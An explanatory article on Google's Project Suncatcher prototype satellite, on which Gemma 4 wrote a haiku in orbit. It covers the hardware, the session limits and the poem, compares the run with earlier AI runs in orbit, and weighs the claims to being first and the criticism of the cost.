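# The haiku Gemma 4 wrote aboard Google's Suncatcher satellite, and the criticism of it

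## The satellite and why Google launched it

On 30 October 2026 Google announced that Gemma 4, one of its language models, had written a haiku aboard a small satellite in reply to a prompt from the ground. The model ran on a chip that Google designs for its own data centres. Travis Beals, the senior director at Google who leads Project Suncatcher, described the reply in *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite* (2026) as the first AI response from a chip of that class in orbit. Project Suncatcher is a research project on running AI computing on solar-powered satellites. SpaceX launched this satellite, the project's first, four weeks before the announcement.

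Some observers dismissed the poem as an expensive stunt. Whether that criticism is fair depends partly on why Google launched the satellite and whether it had stated that purpose before Gemma 4 wrote the poem.

### The chip, the model and the kind of computing

The chip is a Tensor Processing Unit, or TPU. Language models are neural networks, programs that spend most of their running time multiplying large grids of numbers, and a TPU's circuits are laid out for that operation. An ordinary processor can do the same calculations, but it takes longer and uses more energy. *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite* (Rojas, 2026) notes that Google already uses TPUs in data centres on Earth. Spacecraft have traditionally carried radiation-hardened processors, which are much slower than current data-centre chips. AI computing in orbit would need the faster chips to compete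 with AI computing on the ground, so they have to be tested to see whether they keep working in space.

Gemma 4 is an open-weight model from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and they determine what it produces. Anyone can download Gemma's weights and run the model on their own machine, while Google keeps the weights of its flagship Gemini models to itself. The satellite carried a complete copy of Gemma 4. According to *Перший супутник для центру обробки даних Google працює онлайн і пише вірші* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of the event, engineers loaded the model onto the satellite before they sent the first prompt. The ground station sent the question, and the model computed its answer in orbit.

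This kind of computing, running a trained model to get an answer, is called inference. The model takes the prompt, calculates a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The model's weights stay fixed throughout. A short poem takes a few dozen of these steps, and a single chip can do them all if the model fits in its memory.

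Training comes before inference and takes much more computation. The developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to improve its predictions. For a large model, this occupies thousands of chips for weeks, and the chips have to exchange results constantly. Nobody tried to train a model on the satellite. A single satellite with a few chips can do inference, but the biggest AI workloads would need many satellites that pass data to one another about as fast as machines in the same building do.

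### What Project Suncatcher proposes

On 4 November 2025, Google announced Project Suncatcher, a proposed network of solar-powered satellites that carry TPUs. Google's *Meet Project Suncatcher* (2025) presents it as a "research moonshot" in the tradition of the company's earlier work on autonomous vehicles and quantum computing, and says it aims "to one day scale machine learning in space".

The attraction of putting data centres in orbit is electricity. AI companies are short of power and land for data centres on Earth, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *As companies pour billions into Earth-based AI infrastructure*, adds that they also face water shortages and opposition from residents and politicians. A satellite needs no land or grid connection, and in the right orbit it is in sunlight almost all the time.

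A satellite in an ordinary low orbit circles the Earth in about an hour and a half and spends a good part of that time in the planet's shadow. A sun-synchronous orbit passes close to the poles, and its plane turns by about one degree a day, which keeps it at the same angle to the sun all year. If engineers choose the angle so that the satellite follows the line between day and night, where it is always dawn or dusk, its panels stay in sunlight almost constantly.

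Google says that a solar panel in such an orbit can produce up to eight times as much power as one on Earth, and InfoQ's *Google Unveils Project Suncatcher, Envisioning AI Models Running in Space* repeats the figure. Rough arithmetic gives a similar number. Above the atmosphere, a surface facing the sun receives about 1,360 watts per square metre, and in near-constant sunlight the yearly average is not much lower. A square metre of level ground in many temperate places receives roughly an eighth of that, 170 watts, averaged over night, cloud and low winter sun. In a sunny desert the average is more like 270 watts, which reduces the advantage to about five times. Google's "up to" is therefore a necessary qualification, and the figure covers only the sunlight a panel collects, not the cost of getting it into orbit.

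*Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, a preprint (a paper released ahead of formal review) by Google researchers, describes how a cluster of small satellites could do the work of a data centre. According to InfoQ's summary, the researchers simulated clusters of up to 81 satellites at an altitude of around 650 kilometres, flying only hundreds of metres apart and exchanging data by laser. The satellites would fly this close together because a laser beam spreads as it travels, so a nearby receiver catches more of the light, and a stronger signal can carry more data. In the laboratory, one pair of transceivers reached 1.6 terabits per second.

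The researchers' own conclusion was cautious. Via Satellite's *Google Targets In-Space Computing With ‘Project Suncatcher’ Moonshot* (2025) quotes them as saying that the core concepts "are not precluded by fundamental physics or insurmountable economic barriers", along with a list of engineering problems they still had to solve: heat, fast links to the ground, and reliability in orbit. That conclusion justifies running experiments, but it falls well short of showing that orbital data centres would be profitable. Rojas reports a similar view from Brandon Lucia of Carnegie Mellon University, an outside engineer, who called the idea "very sci-fi" but noted that much of the technology already works at the research level.

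Other companies have since announced far bigger plans. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that SpaceX applied to a regulator in early 2026 to launch up to one million data-centre satellites, and that Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's space company, applied in March to launch 51,600. Google had announced Suncatcher some months earlier and has so far put one test satellite into orbit.

### One satellite ahead of the planned two

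Google originally planned to put two prototype satellites in orbit by early 2027. The November 2025 announcement described this next step as a "learning mission" with Planet Labs PBC, which operates a fleet of satellites that photograph the Earth and also builds spacecraft. Via Satellite reported that the pair would test how Google's models and TPUs operate in space and try out the optical links over which satellites would share a machine-learning task.

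Planet is working under a research and development contract. In *Dazzled by the vision of 1000s of satellites for orbital data centers*, de Selding describes it as an order for two small demonstration satellites, to launch in 2027. They would use the platform that Planet is developing for its new Owl satellites, with extended solar arrays. A platform is the standard body of a satellite, with its power supply, steering and radio, to which the builder adds the customer's equipment. De Selding also observed Planet trying to keep investors excited about the contract while conceding that the technology was years away.

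Google first launched a single satellite, which left Vandenberg Space Force Base in California on 1 October 2026 aboard a Falcon 9 rocket. The flight was SpaceX's Transporter-18, a rideshare mission on which many customers buy room on one rocket, and it carried more than a hundred other spacecraft. Beals announced the launch the same day in *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit* (2026) and named Planet as Google's partner in building the satellite. By the next day, Google's team had made contact with the satellite and found it operating as expected, according to Xinhua's *Google launches satellite carrying AI chips to test performance in space* (2026).

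This prototype is in addition to the planned pair. Rojas writes that Google plans to put "two more satellites" into orbit next year to test the connection between them, which would bring the total to three. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google's Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 in orbit and writes a haiku*, also reports two satellites for 2027, connected by lasers and with more power than the prototype, but says their launch depends on the chips holding up in the current tests. The date has become slightly less specific, changing from "by early 2027" to some time in 2027.

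The two tests in the 2025 plan are now separate. The prototype tests whether TPUs work in orbit at all, but it has no partner to exchange data with, so the links can't be tested until the pair launches. This order makes engineering sense, since a fault in the chips or their cooling is better found on one satellite than on two, and Xinhua reports that Google plans to use the prototype's data to refine its later designs. The October demonstration therefore did not test satellites flying in close formation and working as one machine, which is what distinguishes Suncatcher from a computer on a satellite.

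### What the satellite carries

The satellite is about the size of a refrigerator and holds four TPUs. Its solar panels generate up to one kilowatt, about what a microwave oven draws, so it runs only one TPU at a time. Stanciuc calls it a "prototype data centre satellite", which is fair if the emphasis is on "prototype", since a large data centre on Earth can draw a hundred megawatts, a hundred thousand times as much as the satellite's panels generate.

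Much of the rest of the design deals with heat. Data centres on Earth cool their chips with moving air or water, but a vacuum has no air to carry heat away, so the satellite has to radiate it into space. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes heat pipes that carry heat away from the chips and radiators that give it off. The radiators are among the heaviest parts on board, Beals said in remarks reported by Rojas, and Google's team is looking for more efficient ways to cool the chips because every extra kilogram raises the launch price.

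The orbit is sun-synchronous, as in the larger proposal, and the panels are almost always in sunlight, so the satellite doesn't need the heavy batteries it would otherwise need at night. In the 2025 research, the altitude of 650 kilometres refers to the simulated cluster of 81 satellites and the Owl platform to the contract for the pair, so the prototype's altitude and platform may differ.

After launch, Planet was to get the satellite running, and Google was then to switch on the TPUs and test them. Commissioning, which means checking a satellite's systems before it starts work, took about three weeks. Google hopes to run the mission for a year, so the haiku came at the very beginning of the experiments.

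### What Google said before the launch

On 24 September, a week before the launch, Google published *Behind Project Suncatcher, our moonshot to put AI in space* (Beals, 2026), an article on how its engineers were designing the cooling and preparing the hardware for space. In a passage that Rojas quotes, the company said the mission would show how well its chips withstand "the physical stress of spaceflight and the radiation and thermal extremes of space." Reuters' *Google Plans First Test of AI Chips in Space Under Project Suncatcher* (2026) reported the same purpose the next day. Beals called the satellite "a very minimal test" to make sure the chips can run in space.

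The ride to low orbit lasts about ten minutes and subjects the spacecraft to up to ten times the force of gravity, while individual parts such as the chips can undergo 50 to 100 times. According to Rojas, the team prepared the satellite by shaking it along all three axes at the frequencies of a rocket launch. In a separate ground test, engineers ran AI workloads on TPUs while exposing them to a proton beam that imitated the radiation of space.

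That second test helps explain why the satellite ran a language model. An idle chip gives off little heat and makes no calculations that radiation could spoil, so testing how a TPU copes with orbit requires giving it something to compute. On the day of the launch, NPR's *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (2026) reported that the chips would run a version of Gemma in short sessions and use it "to answer simple queries". Publicity may well have influenced the choice of a poem, but a request for a haiku is a simple query, and Google had announced its plan to put such queries to Gemma in orbit four weeks before the poem existed.

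## How the prompt was answered in orbit, and where the 20 minutes comes from

Google's engineers sent Gemma 4 its first prompt in the last week of October, nearly four weeks after the launch. They had spent about three of those weeks on commissioning.

### Three weeks of checks

According to 新智元's *谷歌TPU在太空开机！Gemma 4开口第一句竟是首诗* (2026), a Chinese report, the team switched on and tested the satellite's subsystems one at a time. This is slow, but nobody can repair a satellite in orbit, and if something fails just after a unit comes on, the engineers know where to look. SecurityLab's *Google отправила искусственный интеллект в космос* (2026), a Russian report, lists the onboard computer, the power supply and the computing modules among the parts they checked, and adds that they ran some preliminary machine-learning tests. If so, the haiku was the first answer to a prompt from the ground, but not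 the first calculation a TPU made on the satellite. 문's *구글 첫 우주데이터센터 AI가 보낸 시 한편…"아래로는 푸른 구슬* (2026) puts the machine-learning tests after the three weeks of checks rather than during them.

However, 杨 (2026) writes in a second Chinese report, *谷歌太空原型数据中心完成在轨 AI 测试，卫星 TPU 生成太空主题俳句*, that the engineers asked for a poem instead of giving priority to calibrating the orbit and controlling the spacecraft. That is hard to reconcile with three weeks of subsystem checks. 杨 relies on a report by the American technology site TechCrunch. In the part of that report that Slashdot's *Google's First Data Center Satellite Is Online and Writing Poetry* (2026) reproduces, the engineers send their first prompt only after commissioning.

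### From the ground station to the chip

A TPU can't read a radio message or open a file, so a host computer with an ordinary processor has to start it, send it data and collect its results. The engineers therefore had to switch on the host and then one of the four TPUs before Gemma 4 could answer. In a data centre, the host then copies the model's weights from storage into the TPU's memory, which delivers data much faster. The satellite's host has to do the same in some form.

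Google then sent the prompt up by radio. Stanciuc writes that this happened during a pass, the few minutes when a satellite is in view of a ground station. The prompt asked for a haiku from the point of view of a TPU in orbit, so it can't have been much longer than a sentence. On board, software split the prompt into tokens, and the TPU processed them together, since it had the whole prompt from the start. The poem took more steps, because the model writes one token at a time. When it had finished, software turned the tokens back into text, and the satellite's radio sent it to Earth.

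Very little data had to travel in either direction. The poem has 71 characters, counting spaces and line breaks, and even a radio link of 9,600 bits per second, which is very slow by current standards, would carry it in less than a tenth of a second. The signal needs about a hundredth of a second to cover the distance. Uploading the model would take much longer. At 10 megabits per second, a version of Gemma 4 with 8 gigabytes of weights would need an hour and three quarters of contact time, spread over ten or more passes. That is a good reason to load the model before the first prompt, as the engineers did.

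Beals called the exchange the project's "Hello World" milestone, after the words that a programmer's first exercise in a new language traditionally prints on the screen. The words are useful only because they show that every part between the keyboard and the screen works. For the satellite, those parts included two radio links, a host computer and a TPU.

### The return over Svalbard

The satellite sent the poem down as it flew over Svalbard, a group of Norwegian islands at about 78 degrees north. None of the reports names the ground station that received the poem, but it was probably SvalSat, which is on Svalbard and is one of the largest in the world.

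Operators build stations so far north because a satellite in a sun-synchronous orbit passes close to both poles on every lap while the Earth turns beneath it. At 650 kilometres, the altitude InfoQ gives for Google's simulated clusters, a lap takes about 98 minutes, during which the Earth turns about 24 degrees. The prototype may fly somewhat higher or lower, but that would change these numbers only a little. At the equator, a 24-degree turn shifts the satellite's track by about 2,700 kilometres each lap, so a station there has the satellite in view only about four times a day.

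Lines of longitude converge towards the pole, so at Svalbard's latitude the same 24 degrees spans less than 600 kilometres. A station can receive a satellite at that altitude from more than 2,500 kilometres away. A station on Svalbard therefore gets a pass on every orbit, fourteen or fifteen times a day. The longest passes last about 13 minutes from horizon to horizon.

Google has not said whether it sent the prompt and received the poem during the same pass. This would have been possible if the TPU was running and the model was loaded by the time the satellite rose above the horizon. The satellite could also have stored the finished poem and sent it on the next orbit, more than an hour and a half after receiving the prompt. Or Google could have sent the prompt from a station elsewhere and received the poem over Svalbard. In the second and third cases, most of the time between prompt and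 poem would have been spent waiting for a ground station to come into view. Even if Google published that interval, it would be a poor guide to how long Gemma 4 took to write the haiku.

### Limericks and a report on the satellite

The team then asked for limericks about space and a report on the satellite's systems. According to 新智元, everything was normal, and a Google spokesperson told TechCrunch the same about the satellite as a whole. Stanciuc and 문 write that the report was on the state of the onboard systems, while Сизов writes that Google asked about the orbital conditions around the satellite. Both may be right, since some of a satellite's telemetry, such as its temperatures, depends on its surroundings as well as its equipment.

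The systems prompt was the more technically demanding of the two, because a language model can't accurately report a radiator's current temperature unless other software puts the reading into the prompt or lets the model request it. Without such a connection, Gemma 4 would still have produced a fluent status report, but with invented numbers.

SecurityLab considers this test especially interesting for the project's future. One reason to agree is that engineers can check the model's answer against the satellite's telemetry, which they receive anyway. They couldn't check a limerick that way. But the published accounts leave out how the readings reached the model and whether its report was accurate, so for now the test is evidence that Gemma 4 replied, not that it could monitor a spacecraft.

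### A limit on running time

The 20-minute figure comes from TechCrunch, where Tim Fernholz wrote that the satellite generates up to one kilowatt and, because of the TPU's power demands, "can only turn one on for about 20 minutes at a time" (as quoted by Slashdot). Stanciuc and 杨 cite TechCrunch, and Сизов follows the same report closely in Ukrainian, so their repetition of the figure adds little to its reliability.

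杨 attributes the limit to a shortage of energy and says the satellite has to switch the TPU off and recharge after each session. Stanciuc reports a consistent remark by Omar Sanseviero, who works on Gemma at Google DeepMind, that the model ran on stored solar energy. A battery lets a satellite temporarily use more power than its panels supply. If, for example, the whole spacecraft drew 300 watts more than the panels produced while a TPU was running, it would take 100 watt-hours from the battery in 20 minutes, about as much as a large laptop battery holds. The panels would then need time to replace that energy.

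On the day of the launch, NPR had instead reported that the chips would run for 15 minutes at a time because heat was difficult to manage. 新智元 gives the figure as 20 minutes but also attributes it to heat.

A chip turns practically all the electricity it uses into heat. Radiators can give off only so much heat per second, and the rest warms the metal of the spacecraft. If the radiators fell short by the same 300 watts for 20 minutes, the surplus would warm ten kilograms of aluminium by about 40 degrees Celsius. Designers have good reason to plan the battery and the radiators for sessions of similar length, since a battery that outlasted the cooling would add weight without allowing longer sessions. It is unclear from the reports whether the battery or the cooling reaches its limit first on this satellite.

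NPR described the planned session length before anyone had switched on a TPU in orbit, and TechCrunch wrote after three weeks of tests, so TechCrunch's figure is the better one to use for October. The engineers may have extended the sessions after seeing real temperatures, or the two outlets may have received different round numbers.

TechCrunch notes that the 20-minute limit complicates communication with the ground. A session is longer than any single pass, but too short to last until the next pass over the same station. Engineers who want to read one answer before sending the next prompt have to start the TPU just before the satellite comes into view. Otherwise they have to send several prompts together and collect the answers later. 杨 contrasts these intermittent sessions with data centres on the ground, which compute around the clock. Assuming one session per orbit, a TPU would run for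 about a fifth of the time.

One kilowatt for 20 minutes is only 0.33 kilowatt-hours, enough to bring about three and a half litres of cold water to the boil.

### Whether the poem took 20 minutes

The French site Developpez gave the 20 minutes another meaning. The headline of *Le premier satellite de datacenter de Google est opérationnel* describes the satellite's first practical application as running an AI model "pour écrire un poème de trois lignes pendant 20 mns" (to write a three-line poem for 20 minutes). The wording is slightly odd in French too, because the usual phrase for a poem that took 20 minutes to finish would be "en 20 minutes". "Pendant" gives the length of an activity, so the headline may mean only that the model was running for that long.

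On either reading, Developpez presents the 20-minute limit as though it were the time the poem took. TechCrunch reported how long the satellite can keep a TPU on, and neither TechCrunch nor Google said how long the poem took to write.

The claim does not appear in the reports from other countries. SecurityLab and 문 don't mention the 20 minutes, and Сизов, 杨 and 新智元 describe them as a limit on the chip's running time. The headline is most likely a careless shortening of TechCrunch's sentence.

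It is possible to estimate how long the writing should have taken. To produce one token, a chip has to read the model's weights from its memory once. When it serves a single user, this reading takes longer than the arithmetic, so the memory sets the pace:

time per token ≈ bytes of weights read ÷ bytes the memory delivers per second

The reports don't specify which version of Gemma 4 is on board. Ars Technica's *Google's new Gemma 4 12B model is designed to run* (2026) lists several, from E2B and E4B, which Google optimised for mobile devices, to a 26B model for more demanding work. The numbers stand roughly for billions of parameters, or weights. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, E4B would take up about 8 gigabytes.

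The estimate also needs a speed for the memory, and 1.6 terabytes per second is about right for Trillium. That is the generation of TPU that Google exposed to a proton beam, according to Google Research's *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design*. Whether the satellite carries the same generation is an assumption. Reading 8 gigabytes at that speed takes 5 milliseconds. The haiku has twelve words, which with line breaks and punctuation makes at most about 20 tokens, so E4B would need a tenth of a second to write it. The same calculation for the other versions gives times of the same order:

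| Version of Gemma 4 | Weights at two bytes each | Estimated time per token | Estimated time for 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 4 GB | 2.5 ms | 0.05 s |
| E4B | 8 GB | 5 ms | 0.1 s |
| 12B | 24 GB | 15 ms | 0.3 s |
| 26B | 52 GB | 33 ms | 0.65 s |

The time for the 26B model is an upper bound. The model is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its weights for each token, and it would probably need a more compact format to fit on one chip.

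For the poem to take 20 minutes, the TPU would have had to spend a minute on each token, 12,000 times as long as the estimate for E4B. At the estimated speed, it could generate 240,000 tokens in 20 minutes, about the length of two novels. Even a good phone, with memory that could plausibly deliver 60 gigabytes per second, would take only one to two seconds to write the haiku with E2B.

These estimates could easily be too low by a factor of ten. Software seldom uses a memory's full speed, and engineers might run the chip more slowly to save power. Many recent models can also write out reasoning before they answer, and a thousand tokens of it would add five seconds for E4B. These effects are far too small to explain a 12,000-fold gap.

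Starting the hardware and loading the model takes longer than generating the poem. The host computer and the TPU both have to start. Copying 8 gigabytes of weights from storage takes 8 seconds at one gigabyte per second and 80 seconds at a tenth of that speed. TPU software also has to translate the model into instructions for the chip before the first run, which can take minutes unless the engineers have stored the result beforehand. The TPU may well have been on for several minutes to produce a poem that took a fraction of a second to generate, and the engineers could have left it on for the rest of the session to run other tests. If they did, Developpez would happen to be right about how long the chip was on, but wrong to count all of that time as spent on the poem.

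Google has not released a log with the times of the first and last tokens, which would show how long Gemma 4 took to write the haiku. SecurityLab points out that the company published no figures for the model's performance, power consumption or query speed, or for how long the processor ran without a break. TechCrunch's figure of 20 minutes is the longest possible session, not the length of the session in which Gemma 4 wrote the haiku. The writing time is therefore unknown, though a few seconds or less is far more plausible than 20 minutes.

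## What the poem says and what it was the first of

The poem that came down over Svalbard has three lines:

> Blue marble below  
> Data streams in silent grace  
> Starlight feeds my core.

The poem follows the 5-7-5 syllable pattern that most English speakers expect of a haiku: "Blue mar-ble be-low", "Da-ta streams in si-lent grace", "Star-light feeds my core". *Projekt Suncatcher*, Hüber's report for the German technology site ComputerBase, also prints a sparkle emoji after the last line. Stanciuc and Slashdot omit it, but Hüber's source is Google's own post, so the emoji was probably part of Gemma 4's answer.

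Getting the syllable count right is a small achievement for a language model, because it isn't given the number of syllables in each token and has to learn this from its training text. A Japanese haiku traditionally also includes a word that indicates the season, and this poem has no obvious one.

The imagery is conventional. "The Blue Marble" is the popular name of a photograph of the whole Earth that the Apollo 17 crew took in 1972 from about 29,000 kilometres away. A satellite in low orbit is too close for that view. At 650 kilometres, the altitude of the clusters that Google simulated, the Earth spans about 130 degrees of the view, and less than a twentieth of its surface is visible at once. The phrase fits the human writing about space that Gemma 4 was trained on better than it fits the satellite's surroundings.

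Translators disagree about the second line. Hüber's German version treats "data streams" as a noun, while *Хайку с орбиты Земли* (Цветкова, 2026) and 新智元 treat "streams" as a verb, so that the data flow. The last line fits the hardware best, because the satellite runs on sunlight, which is starlight, and engineers use "core" for the part of a chip that does the calculating.

### The role in the prompt

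The word "my" invites the most interpretation, and the prompt explains it. Stanciuc, citing Thomas Claburn's report for The Register, writes that Google asked the model to write a haiku as if it were a TPU orbiting Earth. 新智元 describes the prompt the same way. In the TechCrunch passage that Slashdot reproduces, the engineers ask for a haiku "about being in space".

TechCrunch's description may be a summary, but the difference affects how the poem reads. If the engineers had named only a topic instead of asking for a TPU's point of view, Gemma 4 would have adopted a machine's voice without being told to. Claburn's account is more reliable, because a journalist shortening the prompt could easily drop the detail about the TPU but would have little reason to add it.

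Language models take on such roles easily. Their training text is full of stories and poems in which an author writes as someone else, and developers then train them further to follow instructions. If a user asked Gemma 4 to write as a lighthouse, it might well mention "my lamp", and nobody would conclude that it had one. "My core" is more confusing because the model really was running on a TPU in orbit, which matched the role, but it could have written the same line on a laptop on the ground.

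The poem is therefore not a report of an experience. It also isn't evidence about whether language models have experiences, because the instruction explains the use of the first person whether or not they do.

Цветкова's headline, for the Russian television channel 5-tv, has AI making contact with a human from space for the first time, by means of a poem. This reverses who contacted whom: Google's engineers wrote first, and the satellite returned an answer. Google did encourage such readings, though. According to 新智元, the company joked that its TPU had just phoned home from space, like the alien in the film *E.T.*

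### What the words can prove

Nothing in the three lines shows where Gemma 4 wrote them. Anyone can download the model, give it the same prompt and get a similar haiku, or an identical one under the right conditions.

Those conditions depend on how the software picks each token from the probabilities that the model calculates. If it always takes the most probable token, the same weights and the same prompt should give the same text every time. Chat software usually picks at random instead, in proportion to the probabilities. The chance of getting the same poem again is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

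P(same poem) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₂₀

If each of 20 tokens had a probability of one half, the chance of picking all 20 would be about one in a million. But the random picks come from a number generator in the software, so engineers who record its starting value, or seed, can repeat them.

*First On-Orbit Demonstration of a Geospatial Foundation Model* (2025) describes a test aboard the International Space Station of a different model, which analyses satellite images. A power fault in the imager prevented the researchers from taking live pictures, so they used test images they had uploaded. The results matched those from the ground except for negligible differences in rounding, which showed that the model and its software worked correctly in space. The match also means that nobody could tell from the results alone which ones came from the station.

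The haiku offers weak evidence that the computation ran correctly. Serious faults in a model's weights or in the chip tend to produce gibberish, and Gemma 4 produced twelve sensible words in the correct metre. But a small fault could have replaced one suitable word with another without any reader noticing. Google could check for such an error by running the prompt on a TPU on the ground with the same software and seed, then comparing the two answers token by token.

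The radio signal shows only that the satellite transmitted the text. A ground station is very unlikely to mistake the signal's source, because its antenna follows the satellite across the sky and the satellite's motion shifts the signal's frequency by roughly 20 parts per million near the horizon. But somebody could in principle have generated the poem on the ground, uploaded it and had the satellite send it back, so proof that the computation took place in orbit has to come from records.

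A timestamped log of commands and replies would rule this out by showing the prompt going up, the TPU switching on, its power use and temperature rising, and the finished text coming down. Google presumably has this log but has not released it. There is no particular reason to suspect a fake. Staff from both Planet and Google worked on the satellite, and another company had already done something very similar.

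The later prompt about the satellite's own systems is a better test, because engineers can check the answer against the telemetry and nobody could have written an accurate report before the launch. Сизов, following TechCrunch, says this request may be more important than the poems.

Even an accurate report wouldn't show where the model was running, because the telemetry also reaches the ground, and a copy of Gemma 4 there could turn it into the same report moments later. Hüber writes only that the team requested telemetry data, which could mean ordinary readings that the satellite sends without a language model.

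### Models that ran in orbit earlier

Starcloud, a startup in Redmond, Washington, backed by the chipmaker Nvidia, had received a message from a Gemma model in orbit more than ten months before Google received the haiku.

Starcloud launched its satellite, Starcloud-1, on 2 November 2025 carrying an Nvidia H100, according to Data Center Frontier's *Starcloud Launches Orbital AI Data Center With NVIDIA H100 GPU* (2025). The H100 is a graphics processing unit, or GPU, a type of chip that AI companies use to train and run their models. The satellite weighs 60 kilograms and, like Google's, is about the size of a refrigerator.

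In December, Gemma ran on Starcloud-1 and generated a message that began "Greetings, Earthlings!" and described its readers as "a fascinating collection of blue and green". The message also gave Gemma's name and its purpose, which was to observe and analyse. It is chattier than the haiku, but the central image is much the same, a blue planet seen from above.

Data Center Frontier wrongly describes Project Suncatcher as part of Starcloud's plans, but Starcloud's own website gives the same chip and month of launch, and also dates the run to December. Starcloud loosely describes the model as "a version of Gemini", though it was Gemma. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, named Gemma in a message of congratulations that Starcloud reproduces, and called the event the "First LLM contact from space" (an LLM is a large language model). Hassabis had therefore credited another company with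 that first long before the haiku.

Starcloud also trained a model in orbit. 新智元 reports that the company trained nanoGPT, a small language model by OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy, on the works of Shakespeare. This is far less demanding than training a commercial model, since the standard version takes a few minutes on one data-centre chip on Earth. But it went further than the inference Google has reported from its satellite.

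Four months later, in April 2026, another satellite used a Gemma model for more practical work. The satellite was YAM-9, which belongs to the space infrastructure company Loft Orbital. Human Progress' *A Satellite Just Learned to Find Things on Its Own*, which quotes TechCrunch, describes how software from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory found areas of interest in response to questions in ordinary language. The run used Gemma 3 as a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in words.

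*Resuming Vision-Language Inference across Onboard Interruptions* (2026) describes how such models work. The model first cuts an image into patches and converts them into visual tokens. It then processes these together with the words of the question and writes its answer the same way Gemma 4 wrote the haiku. This means a satellite can send a short answer over the radio link instead of a large image.

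Barrientos reports in *A Satellite Just Learned to Search Its Own Imagery in Real Time* that YAM-9 ran Gemma 3 on an Nvidia Jetson Orin AGX at an altitude of 500 kilometres. The Jetson, a compact computer for robots and similar machines, draws a few dozen watts, while an H100 can draw several hundred.

| Date | Spacecraft | Hardware | Model | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published December 2025 | International Space Station | IMAGIN-e, an onboard computing payload | A model for satellite images | Analysing uploaded test images |
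| December 2025 | Starcloud-1 | Nvidia H100 | Gemma and nanoGPT | Writing a greeting; training on Shakespeare |
| April 2026 | YAM-9 | Nvidia Jetson Orin AGX | Gemma 3 | Finding areas of interest in images |
| October 2026 | Google's prototype satellite | Google TPU | Gemma 4 | Writing a haiku and limericks; reporting on its systems |

Other cases are older. In 2020 the European Space Agency launched PhiSat-1, a small satellite that used a neural network to discard cloudy images before sending the rest to Earth. The consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton announced in August 2024 that it had run a language model on a computer aboard the International Space Station, so even the first that Hassabis credited to Starcloud is debatable. In China, the company ADA Space and the research institute Zhejiang Lab launched twelve computing satellites in May 2025, reportedly carrying an eight-billion-parameter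 AI model to process data in orbit.

### Which claims to a first hold up

Beals announced Google's result as "the first-ever AI response from a data center class TPU in orbit", a much narrower claim than "the first AI in space". It covers only TPUs, which are chips that Google designs. "Data center class" also excludes the Edge TPU, a chip of about two watts that Google developed for cameras and other small devices, so the claim would hold even if someone had already used one in orbit.

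If Beals had written "AI chip" instead of "TPU", the claim would be false, because Starcloud's earlier greeting was generated on an H100. The H100 is also a data-centre chip, and *Resuming Vision-Language Inference across Onboard Interruptions* calls it "data-center-class".

Beals's claim holds as worded. None of the earlier runs described here used a data-centre TPU, and Google is in a good position to know whether anyone else has put one into orbit. 新智元 points out that, unlike in Starcloud's run, both the model and the chip came from Google. This matters more to Google than to anyone else, but it has some technical significance because chips differ in how well they tolerate heat and radiation. An H100 working in orbit doesn't guarantee that a TPU will work there too.

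Some press coverage broadened the claim. Цветкова calls it the first AI response in history from a processor in orbit, omitting both of Google's qualifications. That is wrong, because Starcloud's greeting came earlier. 新智元 ends by calling a poem the first thing a computer wrote to humanity from the sky, although the same article describes Starcloud's earlier run. Hüber writes that Gemma 4 had processed an answer directly in space for the first time, which is defensible as a statement about Gemma 4 but wrong if read as one about AI in general.

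Coverage of YAM-9 dropped a qualification in the same way. Loft Orbital's *From One Satellite to Constellations* (2026) refers to the "first reported" vision-language model for analysing images of the Earth almost as they arrive. Barrientos omits "reported" and calls YAM-9 the first satellite to run a vision-language model. The word is a sensible precaution, because most versions of Gemma 3 can read images and Starcloud may have run one of them in December 2025 without using that ability.

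The broadest claim, that Google put the first AI data centre into orbit, is in the headline of *Pings in space* (2026), an article in the Australian Computer Society's magazine, Information Age. Starcloud launched a satellite with one working data-centre chip eleven months before Google's launch, so Google was not first if one such chip is enough to make a data centre. If a data centre has to be bigger, Google's satellite hardly qualifies either, because it can power only one TPU at a time. 新智元 compares calling it a space data centre to hanging a cosmic shopping centre's sign on a corner shop. Google would be first only under a definition that counted the chips on board, four against Starcloud's one, and ignored how many can run at once.

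## The criticism that it was an expensive stunt

According to the summary of Developpez's article *Le premier satellite de datacenter de Google est opérationnel*, the satellite's first practical use caused a lot of comment, and "certains observateurs" (some observers) thought it excessively expensive. The summary doesn't identify these observers or specify what they objected to.

### Who objected

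The Register published Thomas Claburn's report on 31 October, the day after Google's announcement. Stanciuc links to the report, and its web address includes the words "a very expensive haiku". The Register's editors like to tease the technology industry in their headlines, so the phrase may be more of a joke than a judgement on Google's budget.

A Slashdot reader using the name Archfeld criticized the project more seriously in a comment under the site's extract from TechCrunch. Archfeld called the cost "exorbitantly high" and the project "a huge waste of resources", and suggested that Google could have built ten solar farms instead. Another reader commented, more crudely, that nobody cared. Developpez may have been referring to Archfeld, Claburn or someone else.

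Other French journalists were mostly friendly. In Numerama, Cadot (2026, *Google envoie un prompt à ses puces d’IA dans l’espace*) called the haiku a "hello world" with class. In Journal du Geek, Rakt (2026, *Google envoie son IA dans l’espace*) wrote that Google is testing whether its chips can work properly in space. In Clubic, Loupia (2026, *Un satellite, une IA et un poème*) explained that the three lines let Google check that the chips work in orbit. Clubic's teaser for that article, however, ends with "Mais à quel prix ?" (But at what price?), followed by small pictures of a satellite, a robot and the Earth. The editors may therefore have been thinking of the environment as well as money.

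Journal du Geek had raised a different problem six days before the launch. In the headline of *Google envoie ses puces IA en orbite avec SpaceX*, Pujol (2026) warned of "un gros problème" (a big problem), meaning the 15-minute limit on running the chips. This criticism is of the hardware, and Google's engineers would be unlikely to dispute it.

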